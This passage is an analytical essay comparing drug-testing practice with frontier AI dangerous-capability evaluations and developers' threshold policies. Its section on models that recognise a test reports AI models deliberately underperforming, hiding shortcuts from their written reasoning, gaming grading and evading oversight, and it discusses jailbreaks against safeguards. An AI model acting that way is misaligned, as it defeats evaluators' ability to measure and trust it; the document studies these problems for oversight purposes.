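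More computing time can have a similar effect, as it did in the simulated network attack. A score therefore describes one version of a model, tested on a particular date with particular tools, prompts and computing limits. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether a higher score a year later reflects a better model or more thorough testing.

The version tested matters because testing often has to start before training ends. Some developers are trying to test an earlier snapshot of a model, then use automated measurements to check that later training has not changed it too much. The Frontier Model Forum says these methods are not yet reliable, so developers make cautious assumptions about how much more capable a later snapshot might be.

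When a model scores low, testers have to work out why. It may have had a poor prompt or a broken tool, which an attacker could fix quickly. It may have a weakness that some attackers could work around in some situations. Or it may lack the ability, which is the only cause that should reassure a developer for long. Some developers test versions of their models with fewer safety restrictions to avoid mistaking a refusal for inability. A model may also underperform deliberately, which takes separate checks to detect.

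How hard testers should try depends on who might misuse the model. Google assumes that outsiders may put significantly more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than its own testers do, so it wants its evaluations to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does. For that capability, it may also use its own rate of progress as evidence, which is closer to observing the outcome than any test score.

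Because results can go out of date, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that a developer either treat a result as valid for a limited time and specify when it will test again, or leave room for improvement when it sets the trigger.

### How large a safety buffer has to be

Google leaves that room through its alert thresholds. The safety buffer has to be at least as large as the progress that could occur before the next assessment. If ability doubles every d months and assessments are g months apart, the alert should sit no higher than

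critical level × 2^(−g/d)

Suppose measured ability doubles every four months and assessments are three months apart. Ability then grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.68, between assessments, so the alert must be set at about 1/1.68, or 60 percent, of the critical level. A model just below the alert today would be at about the critical level by the next assessment.

| Doubling time | Alert with a 3-month gap | Alert with a 6-month gap |
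|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 35% of critical level | 13% of critical level |
| 4 months | 59% | 35% |
| 8 months | 77% | 59% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% |

The calculation requires a quantity that can meaningfully double, such as the number of steps a model can complete in a row. If the critical level is 40 steps, the alert should be at about 24. The rule does not work for the percentage of questions a model gets right, because a model at 60 percent cannot double its score.

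Google's framework gives no growth rate, and the closest measurements come from other companies. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores rose from 27 to 76 percent in three months in 2025, which is equivalent to doubling every two months. That rate is twice as fast as the four-month assumption and would put the alert at about 36 percent of the critical level. The scores could not have kept rising at that rate for another three months, because they cannot exceed 100 percent.

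More recently, Anthropic's capability index rose at 43.6 points a year up to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, compared with an earlier trend of 16.4. An index that combines many benchmarks has no natural zero, so "twice as capable" has no meaning on it and the buffer has to be set in points. A three-month gap requires a buffer of about 11 points at the faster rate but only four at the earlier one, so a developer that relied on the earlier trend would have had well under half the buffer it needed. Neither measurement shows how fast a model is approaching a particular danger, because the index measures general ability and the hacking exercise covers only one kind of skill.

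A realistic buffer has to cover more than the gap between assessments. Suppose the developer needs another month to put safeguards in place, and outsiders might get 1.5 times as much out of the model as its testers did. With a four-month doubling time, allowing for the extra month lowers the alert from 59 to 50 percent of the critical level, and allowing for what outsiders might achieve lowers it to 33 percent. Models would then cross the alert more than six months before they reached the critical level. With this lower alert, the developer would spend much of that time examining models that were still harmless.

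The formula assumes smooth growth, but ability often jumps when a developer trains a new model. If a new model jumps past both levels, Google's full assessment before the first outside release should catch it, at least before the public can use the model. The buffer matters more for changes that don't trigger a full assessment, such as a later version that seems only slightly better or a tool that someone outside Google builds. Google says it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if faster progress makes the buffer too small. In the formula, that means reducing g or recalculating with a smaller d. Testing every month instead of every three would raise the alert threshold from 59 to 84 percent of the critical level and reduce false alarms, but only if the tests are quick enough to run monthly, which an eight-week laboratory trial is not.

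### Testing the same model again

AI testers can repeat a test more easily than a drug laboratory can. A donor provides one sample, and by the time anyone asks for another, the donor's body has cleared some of the drug. A developer that keeps a copy of a model's weights can test the same model a thousand times, even years later.

A developer can retest the same model with only one thing changed. This lets it separate causes that a toxicologist cannot, because no one can return a donor to the moment of the first sample. Suppose a model completes 30 percent of a set of tasks at launch, and the developer runs the same weights on the same tasks a year later with newer tools. If the model now completes 45 percent, and the testers ran enough attempts to rule out chance, the extra 15 percentage points came from the tools. Repeating this for several models would show how much abilities usually grow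 after release, which a developer needs to know to set the elicitation part of its buffer.

A urine test gives one number for one moment, but AI testers can vary the difficulty of the tasks and the computing time allowed to find where a model starts to fail. If the success rate has levelled off by the highest time limit, more computing time alone is unlikely to reveal much more. If the rate is still rising, that suggests the score is too low. Testers can also give newly written tests to older models, which puts old and new scores on one scale. The older models cannot have memorised tasks written after their training ended, though they could still look up the answers if they have internet access.

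Only automated tests are easy to repeat. A trial with people needs new participants each time, because someone who has already planned a simulated attack is no longer a novice.

A driver who was impaired last night may be safe today because the body has cleared the drug, but a model does not lose a capability this way. If its weights have once produced a working attack on a hardened system, anyone with those weights and the same tools can try to produce it again. A demonstrated ability therefore remains good evidence for as long as copies of the weights exist, while a failure to demonstrate it becomes weaker evidence with every new tool. The uplift can still shrink, because it depends on what people could do without the model. If defenders repair the flaws the model exploits, or equally capable models become available to everyone, the same ability adds less harm than it did on the day of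 the test.

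## Confirming a positive and detecting a spoiled test

The hypothetical screening test gave 386 positives among 10,000 people, and 196 of those came from people who had not used the drug. A programme can tolerate that many mistakes at the screening stage if it catches nearly all of them before anyone loses a job. Drug testing does this with a second test, a physician's review and a spare bottle of urine, and it also checks that the sample was fit to test. AI developers also check again when a model crosses an alert threshold, but their second check is usually much less independent of the first.

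### How few false positives survive

A confirmatory test is useful mainly because it fails for different reasons from the screening test. A harmless molecule can set off the screening immunoassay if part of it resembles the drug. To cause a false positive in the confirmatory test too, it would have to travel through a long, thin column at the same speed as the drug and break into pieces of the same weight.

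Suppose mass spectrometry confirms the positive result for 99 percent of the users who reach it and one in 1,000 of the non-users. The table compares it with two cheaper choices. One is to repeat the same immunoassay, which would reproduce perhaps 80 percent of the false positives because the molecule that caused them is still in the urine. The other is to run a second immunoassay that has the same error rates but uses antibodies that react to different harmless molecules.

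| Second test | Users still positive | Non-users still positive | Share of positives that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 196 | 49% |
| Same immunoassay again | 190 | 157 | 55% |
| Different immunoassay, equally accurate | 181 | 4 | 98% |
| Mass spectrometry | 188 | 0.2 | 99.9% |

The different immunoassay is no more accurate than the first, yet it removes 192 of the 196 false positives, while repeating the first one removes only 39. Most of the benefit of confirmation therefore comes from using a second test whose errors are independent of the first test's, and the greater accuracy of mass spectrometry adds a little more.

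Confirmation cannot detect the ten users the screening test missed, because the laboratory does not retest their urine. Mass spectrometry misses two more, so the programme misses 12 of the 200 users.

Even very different tests can share a weakness. The two mirror-image forms of methamphetamine have the same mass and break into the same fragments, so ordinary mass spectrometry could not show that the donor's positive result came from a decongestant inhaler.

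### What chemistry leaves to the physician

Suppose that 30 of the 196 non-users had the drug in their urine because a doctor had prescribed it. Mass spectrometry correctly confirms all 30. The laboratory reports 218 positives, and only 86 percent are from people who used the drug illegally. If 28 of the 30 patients show the reviewing physician a valid prescription, two innocent people remain among the positives and the share rises to 99 percent.

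HHS knows much less about physicians' mistakes than about laboratories'. In SAMHSA's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs using Urine* (2023), the department acknowledged that it had no system-wide way to find reviews that broke its rules, and so no data on how often this happened. It now requires physicians who review federal agency samples to report twice a year every laboratory positive they changed to a negative, with the reason. Several commenters objected, and one warned that the reports would amount to "a database of legal drug use".

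The new reports may help HHS notice when a physician wrongly accepts an excuse. They omit cases where a physician wrongly rejects one, the mistake that causes innocent people to lose their jobs, because those results stay positive.

The physician's discretion is also narrow. SAMHSA clarified in the same revision that only prescription medicines can count as a legitimate medical explanation. Doctors cannot prescribe marijuana under federal law, so a patient who uses it legally under state law still gets a positive result.

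### A second bottle and samples with known answers

A donor who disputes a positive can have another certified laboratory test bottle B. That laboratory also uses mass spectrometry, but it is a different company with its own staff and instruments. The second test protects the donor against a mix-up or contamination at the first laboratory, as in the case where the first laboratory reported 10,786 ng/mL and the second found nothing. It cannot reveal a mistake made before the collector divided the urine. If the collector put one donor's identification number on another donor's bottles, both laboratories would correctly find the drug and the wrong person would lose the job.

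Blind samples test the laboratory itself. HHS requires each federal agency to send samples of known content along with the real ones, with ordinary-looking paperwork so that the laboratory cannot tell them apart. At least 3 percent of the agency's samples must be blind, up to a maximum of 400 blind samples a year, and about three-quarters of the blind samples should be negative.

An agency that sends 400 blind samples therefore includes about 300 negatives. If the laboratory reports all 300 correctly, the exact 95 percent interval for its false-positive rate runs from 0 to about 1.2 percent. With 3,000 correctly reported negatives from ten such agencies, the upper end falls to about 0.12 percent. A programme could check a false-positive rate like the example's 1 in 1,000 this way, but only because someone can prepare urine that is known to contain no drug.

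### When the sample itself is wrong

A negative result means little if the sample is not normal urine. Federal laboratories therefore run validity tests on every specimen, separately from the drug tests. They measure creatinine and acidity and look for substances that do not belong in urine. If creatinine is low, they also measure specific gravity, the density of the urine relative to water.

| Verdict | What the laboratory found | What usually follows |
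|---|---|---|
| Dilute | Low creatinine and low specific gravity, but within the human range | The drug result stands, with a note that the sample was dilute |
| Invalid | Contradictory measurements, unusual acidity, or interference with the drug test | The physician questions the donor and cancels the test, often followed by a new collection under observation |
| Substituted | Creatinine and specific gravity that do not fit human urine | The donor has refused to test |
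| Adulterated | A foreign substance, or acidity outside anything the body produces | The donor has refused to test |

A dilute sample contains between 0.02 and 0.2 milligrams of creatinine per millilitre. The federal programme doesn't correct the drug concentration for the extra water, but the employer can see from the note that a negative from such a sample is weaker evidence than most negatives.

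The "invalid" verdict allows for innocent causes. On the pH scale of acidity, urine from 4.5 up to 9 is acceptable. A sample at 9.2 is invalid, and one at 11 or above is adulterated. The pH of urine that spends several days in a hot delivery van can drift slightly above 9. The programme can't fairly accuse the donor of cheating or safely call the sample negative at that point, so it draws no conclusion and collects another sample.

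People still disagree about where to draw that line. In 2023 HHS widened the definition of a substituted sample to include one with an abnormal level of a biomarker, a substance that normal human urine should contain. One commenter told SAMHSA that some genuine samples fall outside the human range and that laboratories should report them as invalid. HHS kept the definition but promised to confirm that any biomarker test was sound before allowing laboratories to use it. HHS does not require every laboratory to offer biomarker testing.

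### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: a flag that Google later withdrew

Google's testing of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, shows how a second look works in AI. The model pursues several lines of reasoning in parallel, and it differed so much from earlier Gemini 2.5 models that Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability evaluations on it.

Google's critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons then covered a model that could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", making it substantially easier to cause mass casualties. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Deep Think had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to reach the alert threshold for this level. It scored higher than earlier models on every multiple-choice benchmark the card lists, and its answers to open-ended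 questions were often more detailed. Google also had experts probe the model in depth, which was not a standard part of its internal tests.

After these tests, Google wrote under "CCL reached?" that it needed more evaluation. It released the model anyway, with filters, monitoring for misuse and restrictions on abusive accounts. It also relied on an internal safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google did not disclose the details of its threat models because it feared they would help attackers.

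In its November report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said it had at first been unable to rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical capability level (CCL), but that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". This explanation was one sentence in the report's summary, with no new test result. Google had also revised its framework in September, although its wording suggests that it judged Deep Think by the earlier definition.

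When a laboratory reverses a positive result, the donor can find out that the second bottle contained no metabolite. Outsiders learned only that Google had changed its conclusion about Deep Think, so they cannot tell whether it made a new measurement or interpreted the old one more leniently. The reversal may well have been right, since Google had acknowledged in August that a real attack would require restricted materials and specialised skills, which the model's knowledge alone would not supply.

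Google explained more of its reasoning a year later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, reports that the model reached the weapons alert threshold because some of the experts who tested it obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both attack scenarios. Google still judged it to be below the critical level, because the average scores from this testing were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

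Both decisions rested on the same expert testing. The alert was based on the best results and its withdrawal partly on the average results, as if a laboratory screened a sample on its highest reading and confirmed it on the mean of the same readings. The model's need for steering is a good reason to doubt that it would help a novice. The critical level concerns people with low to medium resources, though, and the need for steering is less reassuring about a trained biologist with little money, who might resemble the experts who succeeded. A separate test with such biologists using the model would have been closer to a confirmation.

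### Gemini 4 Argon: releasing a model without an answer

In October 2026 Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached its biological and cyber critical capability levels (CCLs), and it relied on safety cases. Google had used the same approach as a temporary measure for Deep Think. It formally designates such models "cannot rule out being at the CCL", and Google DeepMind said in its Gemini 3 Pro report that it applies safeguards to them accordingly.

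In a safety case, once Google accepts that a model may be dangerous, it mainly has to show that its safeguards will stop people from misusing the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) therefore has a chapter on these safeguards, with evaluations of their coverage and their resistance to jailbreaks, which are requests built to get around them.

Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a model is at the critical level, and its safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts at misuse. The expected harm is then the same as from an unprotected model with a 2 percent chance of being at that level. Testers can check the safeguards' success rate much more directly than the chance that the model is at the critical level, because they can attack the safeguards without hurting anyone.

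A measured 95 percent may not last, however. When one attacker finds a request that works, others can copy it, and the safeguards may then fail nearly every time until Google repairs them. Filters on a public service also don't stop someone who steals the model's weights. The argument for releasing the model therefore depends on the tests before release, how fast Google notices and repairs a failure, and how well it protects the weights.

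Drug testing has no equivalent of this outcome, since an unconfirmed positive counts as a negative and the donor returns to work without extra supervision. The same rule would be dangerous for AI, where the second check is much weaker than mass spectrometry and missing a dangerous capability could lead to many deaths.

### Who takes the second look

A second review of the same results by the same staff resembles the repeated immunoassay, which removed only a fifth of the false positives. If their threat model leaves out a way to carry out an attack, the second review will leave it out too. Testing by outsiders who design their own tests is closer to the second immunoassay with different antibodies.

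Google DeepMind hired outside groups to test Gemini 3 Pro using their own methods. On chemical and biological risks, the testers found that the model might save trained users time but gave people with less training minimal help, and sometimes hindered them. On radiological and nuclear risks, they rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four levels from minimal to catastrophic. Google described both findings as consistent with its own.

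This agreement is evidence, since the outside groups could have found something worse. But Google chose the groups, reviewed their findings and decided what the findings meant for the critical level. The groups also tested an earlier version of the model, whereas the second laboratory in a drug dispute tests urine from the same specimen as the first. Google relied on its own capability tests to show that the final version was not materially different, so part of the outside confirmation depended on those tests.

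Some outside evaluators publish their own results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for about a week in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. On SecureBio's question sets, GPT-5.5 was the best model or among the best and beat every human expert score. Its results on tasks that required it to work as an agent were strong but less conclusive. A week is far too short for a laboratory trial with novices.

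Companies also publish too little for other researchers to repeat the second look. *STREAM* is a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports against it. The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals for the Virology Capabilities Test but left out the human experts' scores, while the reports on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 gave the experts' scores but left out the confidence intervals. None of the three included example questions, full details of elicitation, or a statement of what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Without that statement, an outsider can't tell whether a new result should overturn the company's judgement.

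Sometimes outsiders could not find out who had tested a model. In August 2025 British lawmakers complained that Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations" and that the company would not confirm whether government agencies had taken part in testing. Google then said that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined the model, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

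A company can instead let outsiders inspect how it reached its conclusion. In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. It asked an internal team and METR to review the argument, and published both reviews with the report. It called this a pilot for a possible future system of accountability.

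By late 2026, that kind of access had grown. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, each working within an agreed scope. The groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

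In its October 2026 review of a later Anthropic risk report, METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. But examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A group running its own tests for a week through an ordinary connection would have had little chance of learning this.

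Embedded evaluators resemble laboratory inspectors more than a second laboratory. They can look for a broken tool, a badly run test or a result missing from the final report, but they add no new measurement of the model unless they run their own tests. They depend on the company for access. Because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, a mistaken assumption at METR could affect its review of both. HHS certifies drug laboratories, sets their rules and can withdraw their certification, while no AI evaluator under these agreements has comparable power over a developer.

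### Models that recognise a test

A second look is of little use if the model behaved differently because it knew it was being tested. A model may recognise a test from artificial details in the task, then refuse more often, take more care or deliberately do badly. Recognition alone does not spoil a capability test, because the model may still try, as most students do in an exam. But it makes a low score less trustworthy, just as dilution does for a negative drug test. Deliberate underperformance is closer to substituting the sample, because the score no longer measures the model's ability.

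Google tests for the skills a model would need to do this, using 11 evaluations of situational awareness (how well a model can work out its own circumstances) and five of stealth (how well it can get around oversight unnoticed). Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the 11 awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Nine months later, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could tell when it was being tested but could not get past the testing environment's restrictions. It judged the model to be below the tracked level for these skills.

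A model that is good at hiding its abilities could also hide that skill in a stealth evaluation, a weakness that creatinine tests do not have. A high stealth score is therefore informative, but a low one is reassuring only if testers have other evidence that the model was trying to do well.

One source of such evidence is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which testers can read for signs that a model has recognised a test or decided to hold back. But training can make this reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.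 Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have overestimated how much the model had improved.

Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, partly for this reason. Dragan and Popa also reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Gaming can spoil a test by making a model look more capable than it is, instead of less.

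Developers could also build a check more like creatinine by pairing each dangerous task with a harmless one that needs the same skills. Suppose a model completes 80 of 100 harmless tasks but only 35 of their dangerous counterparts, while earlier models did about equally well on both. The gap of 45 percentage points is about seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Testers would then have to find out whether the model had refused or held back, or whether the dangerous tasks were harder in some way they had overlooked. Further training on similar tasks can help separate these causes, because a model that already has a skill should recover it faster than one that has to learn it.

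Testers need blind samples too. A developer could train a model to hide an ability it is known to have, mix it with ordinary models, and ask the evaluation team to find it. If the team misses half of such models, finding no sign of hiding in a new model is weak evidence that it hides nothing. Even a high detection rate might not apply to a model that learned to hide abilities on its own, because it might do so differently.

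The weapons chapter of Google DeepMind's report on Argon has a subsection on this problem, "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". The cyber chapter has a subsection on elicitation but none on this problem. The results tables for Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash have no verdict equivalent to "invalid". They list a critical level as either not reached or needing more evaluation, and they report a model's ability to recognise tests as a separate finding that does not change the other verdicts.

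The closest equivalent to an invalid drug test is "cannot rule out", since Google counts the limits of its evaluations among the reasons to use that designation. But it also covers borderline scores from sound tests. More tasks of the same kind might resolve a borderline score, but they would not help if the test itself had failed. By reporting a separate "invalid" verdict, a developer would show outsiders which problem it had and commit itself to finding a better test. It would need to keep the safeguards in place until then, because a failed test cannot support a negative result.

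## Changing a threshold after results come in

On January 20, 2023, the US armed forces stopped reporting positive drug tests for codeine. According to Curtis, the military programme was concerned that eating far fewer poppy seeds than it had allowed for could produce a positive. The seeds themselves contain no opiates, but the plant's latex, which contains codeine and morphine, can contaminate them during harvest.

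On March 4, 2024, the Defense Department raised the codeine cutoff from 2,000 to 4,000 ng/mL. It also added a test for thebaine, an opioid from the poppy plant that can appear in the urine of people who have eaten poppy seeds. If a sample contains 4,000 to 10,000 ng/mL of codeine and at least 5 ng/mL of thebaine, the laboratory reports it as negative.

| Codeine (ng/mL) | Thebaine (ng/mL) | Old rule | New rule |
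|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | Positive | Negative |
| 6,000 | 8 | Positive | Negative |
| 6,000 | 2 | Positive | Positive |
| 12,000 | 8 | Positive | Positive |

A higher cutoff alone could not separate the second sample from the third, because they contain the same amount of codeine. The new rule can still give wrong results. Someone who misuses codeine tablets and also eats a poppy-seed muffin could pass with nearly 10,000 ng/mL, and the programme's officials still advise service members to avoid the seeds.

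The department applied the new rule to every codeine positive pending since the suspension began. This corrected an error, because the reason for the change was a fact about poppy seeds that would have been true even if nobody had tested positive that month. If a commander had instead asked for the same cutoff of 4,000 because his best pilot had tested at 3,000, the only argument for it would have been that he disliked a result.

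Choosing a rule after seeing the result also causes more errors, even if every available rule is reasonable. Suppose two rules each miss 10 percent of dangerous models, and their errors are independent. A developer that picks one rule in advance misses 10 percent of dangerous models, while a developer that tries both and keeps whichever clears the model misses 19 percent, since 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

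Banning threshold changes after results come in would be worse than allowing them, because people often discover from the results that a threshold is wrong. HHS raised the civilian opiate cutoff in the 1990s only after physicians had overturned most of the positive results. But a change needs some support besides the result that prompted it.

### How HHS changes a federal cutoff

Every year, the Secretary of HHS must publish in the Federal Register the list of substances and cutoffs used to test federal civilian employees. In March 2026, HHS changed none of the cutoffs, but it announced edits to two footnotes and restated that the current list had applied since July 7, 2025. HHS had published that list on January 16, 2025, almost six months before it took effect, so donors could not face an unannounced cutoff.

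When HHS changes a cutoff, it gives its reasons and answers objections, as it did for fentanyl. This procedure does not guarantee the right cutoff. HHS kept its codeine cutoff at 2,000 ng/mL, so a laboratory would report a sample at 3,000 ng/mL as positive for a civil servant and negative for a soldier. HHS and the Defense Department may have judged the evidence on poppy seeds differently, or they may weigh false positives and false negatives differently. Because both publish their cutoffs, outsiders can at least see the disagreement and ask about it.

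### Google's recalibrated weapons alert

Google revised its framework in September 2025, between the releases of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under the old framework. In November, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold under the revised framework.

Google said its earlier method had focused mainly on "model capability in isolation", while the new one more directly assessed how much harm a model might add in the real world. Google had changed its definition of the critical level to match. The definition now includes attackers with medium as well as low resources, which makes the level easier to reach, but it also requires additional expected harm "at severe scale", which makes it harder to reach.

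This is a good reason for a change, since high exam scores are weak evidence of practical help. But Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, and its score on the Virology Capabilities Test was not significantly different. So the new rule may explain much of the difference between the two verdicts. Outsiders cannot tell how much, because Google reported each model's alert status under only one rule.

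| Model | Weapons alert under the old framework | Weapons alert under the new framework |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not reported | Not reached |

Either missing verdict would help explain why the flag disappeared. If Deep Think also fell below the new alert threshold, the rule change would be enough to explain it. If Deep Think still reached the threshold, the explanation would have to be a difference between the models or in the evidence about them.

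Some evidence suggests that Google did not revise the framework just to remove a flag. Gemini 3 Pro still reached the cyber alert threshold under the new framework, as two Gemini 2.5 models had under the old one. Google also kept its weapons safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro, so it gained little from the lower verdict. In August 2026, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the revised weapons alert threshold.

A more lasting concern is the rule that lets Google update an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, provided the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable. In the earlier example, ability doubles every four months and Google tests every three, so an alert threshold of 24 steps gives warning before a model reaches the critical level of 40. Suppose a model completes 26 steps and Google's experts decide that it is harmless. Raising the threshold to 30 would be justified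 only if ability were doubling about every seven months, or if Google began testing about every seven weeks. Otherwise, a model that completed 29 steps would trigger no alert and could reach 40 in less than two months, before the next assessment.

The same calculation can justify lowering an alert if progress speeds up. If Google moves an alert, the reason should therefore be a new estimate of the rate of progress, the time between tests or the critical level itself. Finding one harmless model just above the alert does not justify raising it.

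According to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, was still the newest on September 23. Parts of it are stricter than before. Google added the lower "tracked" levels and recommended stronger protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals for models that reach the weapons, cyber or manipulation levels.

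Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a newsletter review, welcomes these changes but objects that the framework still depends on Google's own judgement. Google may involve outsiders "as needed" but does not specify when, in what role or with what information. The review also criticises Google for not saying who makes which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when its teams disagree.

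### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's earlier policies matched preset levels of capability with preset safeguards. The company committed to pausing development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now distinguishes between safeguards it plans to have regardless of what its competitors do and stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone.

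One of Anthropic's reasons was the "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its other reasons did not concern measurement. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and one company might not be able to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest security standard for model weights as "currently not possible". It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

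These may be good reasons for changing what happens after a flag, but they don't show that the thresholds were set at the wrong level. An employer that can't replace workers who test positive might stop dismissing them, but that wouldn't mean it had found a better cutoff.

The consequences of a flag can still affect whether a company raises it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so could have forced very expensive safeguards or a pause.

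Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, mainly because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They viewed it more favourably after studying it. The old commitment already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was not matching them, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise the company might not keep. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on its models' risks. But Williams and Freund still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and they worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

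Anthropic's treatment of cyberattacks is harder to defend. The old policy listed cyber operations as a capability Anthropic was still assessing, with no formal threshold. Version 3.0 removed the reference without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may no longer have thought such attacks likely to be catastrophic. When Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in the simulated network attack, Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi (2026) accepts that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own but finds it odd to leave them out of the main threats.

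Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Many models already met the old wording if readers took it literally. Since May 26, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for the experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, specifies a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

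The new wording is much more precise, and fixing the baseline at 2023 prevents it from rising with each new release. But models that were over the threshold under a literal reading of the old wording are now below it. Zvi objects that the new wording covers only whether a model can replace scarce expertise, not other ways to develop a new weapon. It might miss a model that made such a weapon much easier to build in some other way, which the old wording might have covered.

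### Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

Two weeks before the February rewrite, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If it could, the policy required an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them.

Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised such a report for every later model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not have to rely only on its judgement about the threshold.

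Anthropic then replaced the threshold, and revised the replacement twice by July.

| In force from | What crosses the AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A model that can fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's work |
| February 24, 2026 | A model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
| April 2, 2026 | The same idea, with "progress" meaning the capabilities of AI models, not the productivity of researchers |
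| July 8, 2026 | Models that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubled rate of progress that probably reflects automation and seems likely to accelerate further |

Under the February version, Anthropic no longer promised an affirmative case for crossing the threshold. The timing looks bad, because the company removed the lower threshold while it was struggling to show that its models were below it. But Opus 4.6 had already received a favourable verdict under the old rule, so there was no flag to erase, and Anthropic had disclosed the difficulty itself. The change mattered more for later models, which could now automate an entry-level job without crossing any AI research threshold.

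Anthropic's February risk report also concluded that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. METR also objects that Anthropic overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

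The July revision dealt with a different problem. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 20 points a year and would slow to 10 without AI's help, but AI keeps it at 20. AI would have doubled the rate of progress without any visible acceleration. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady trend might just continue. It acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

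In an amended share prospectus on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier, Anthropic had judged its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be below the threshold. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

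METR calculated from the unredacted version of Anthropic's August report that progress was 1.97 times the baseline, just below the threshold of 2. It thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Outsiders cannot check the November decision in the same way, because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it.

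The announcement fits the argument that companies more readily declare a threshold crossed when the consequences for them are milder. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to respond with security research, detailed records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and outside review, but it does not have to pause. A critic could object that such a mild response gives the public less protection than the old policy promised.

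### The company being tested writes the rule

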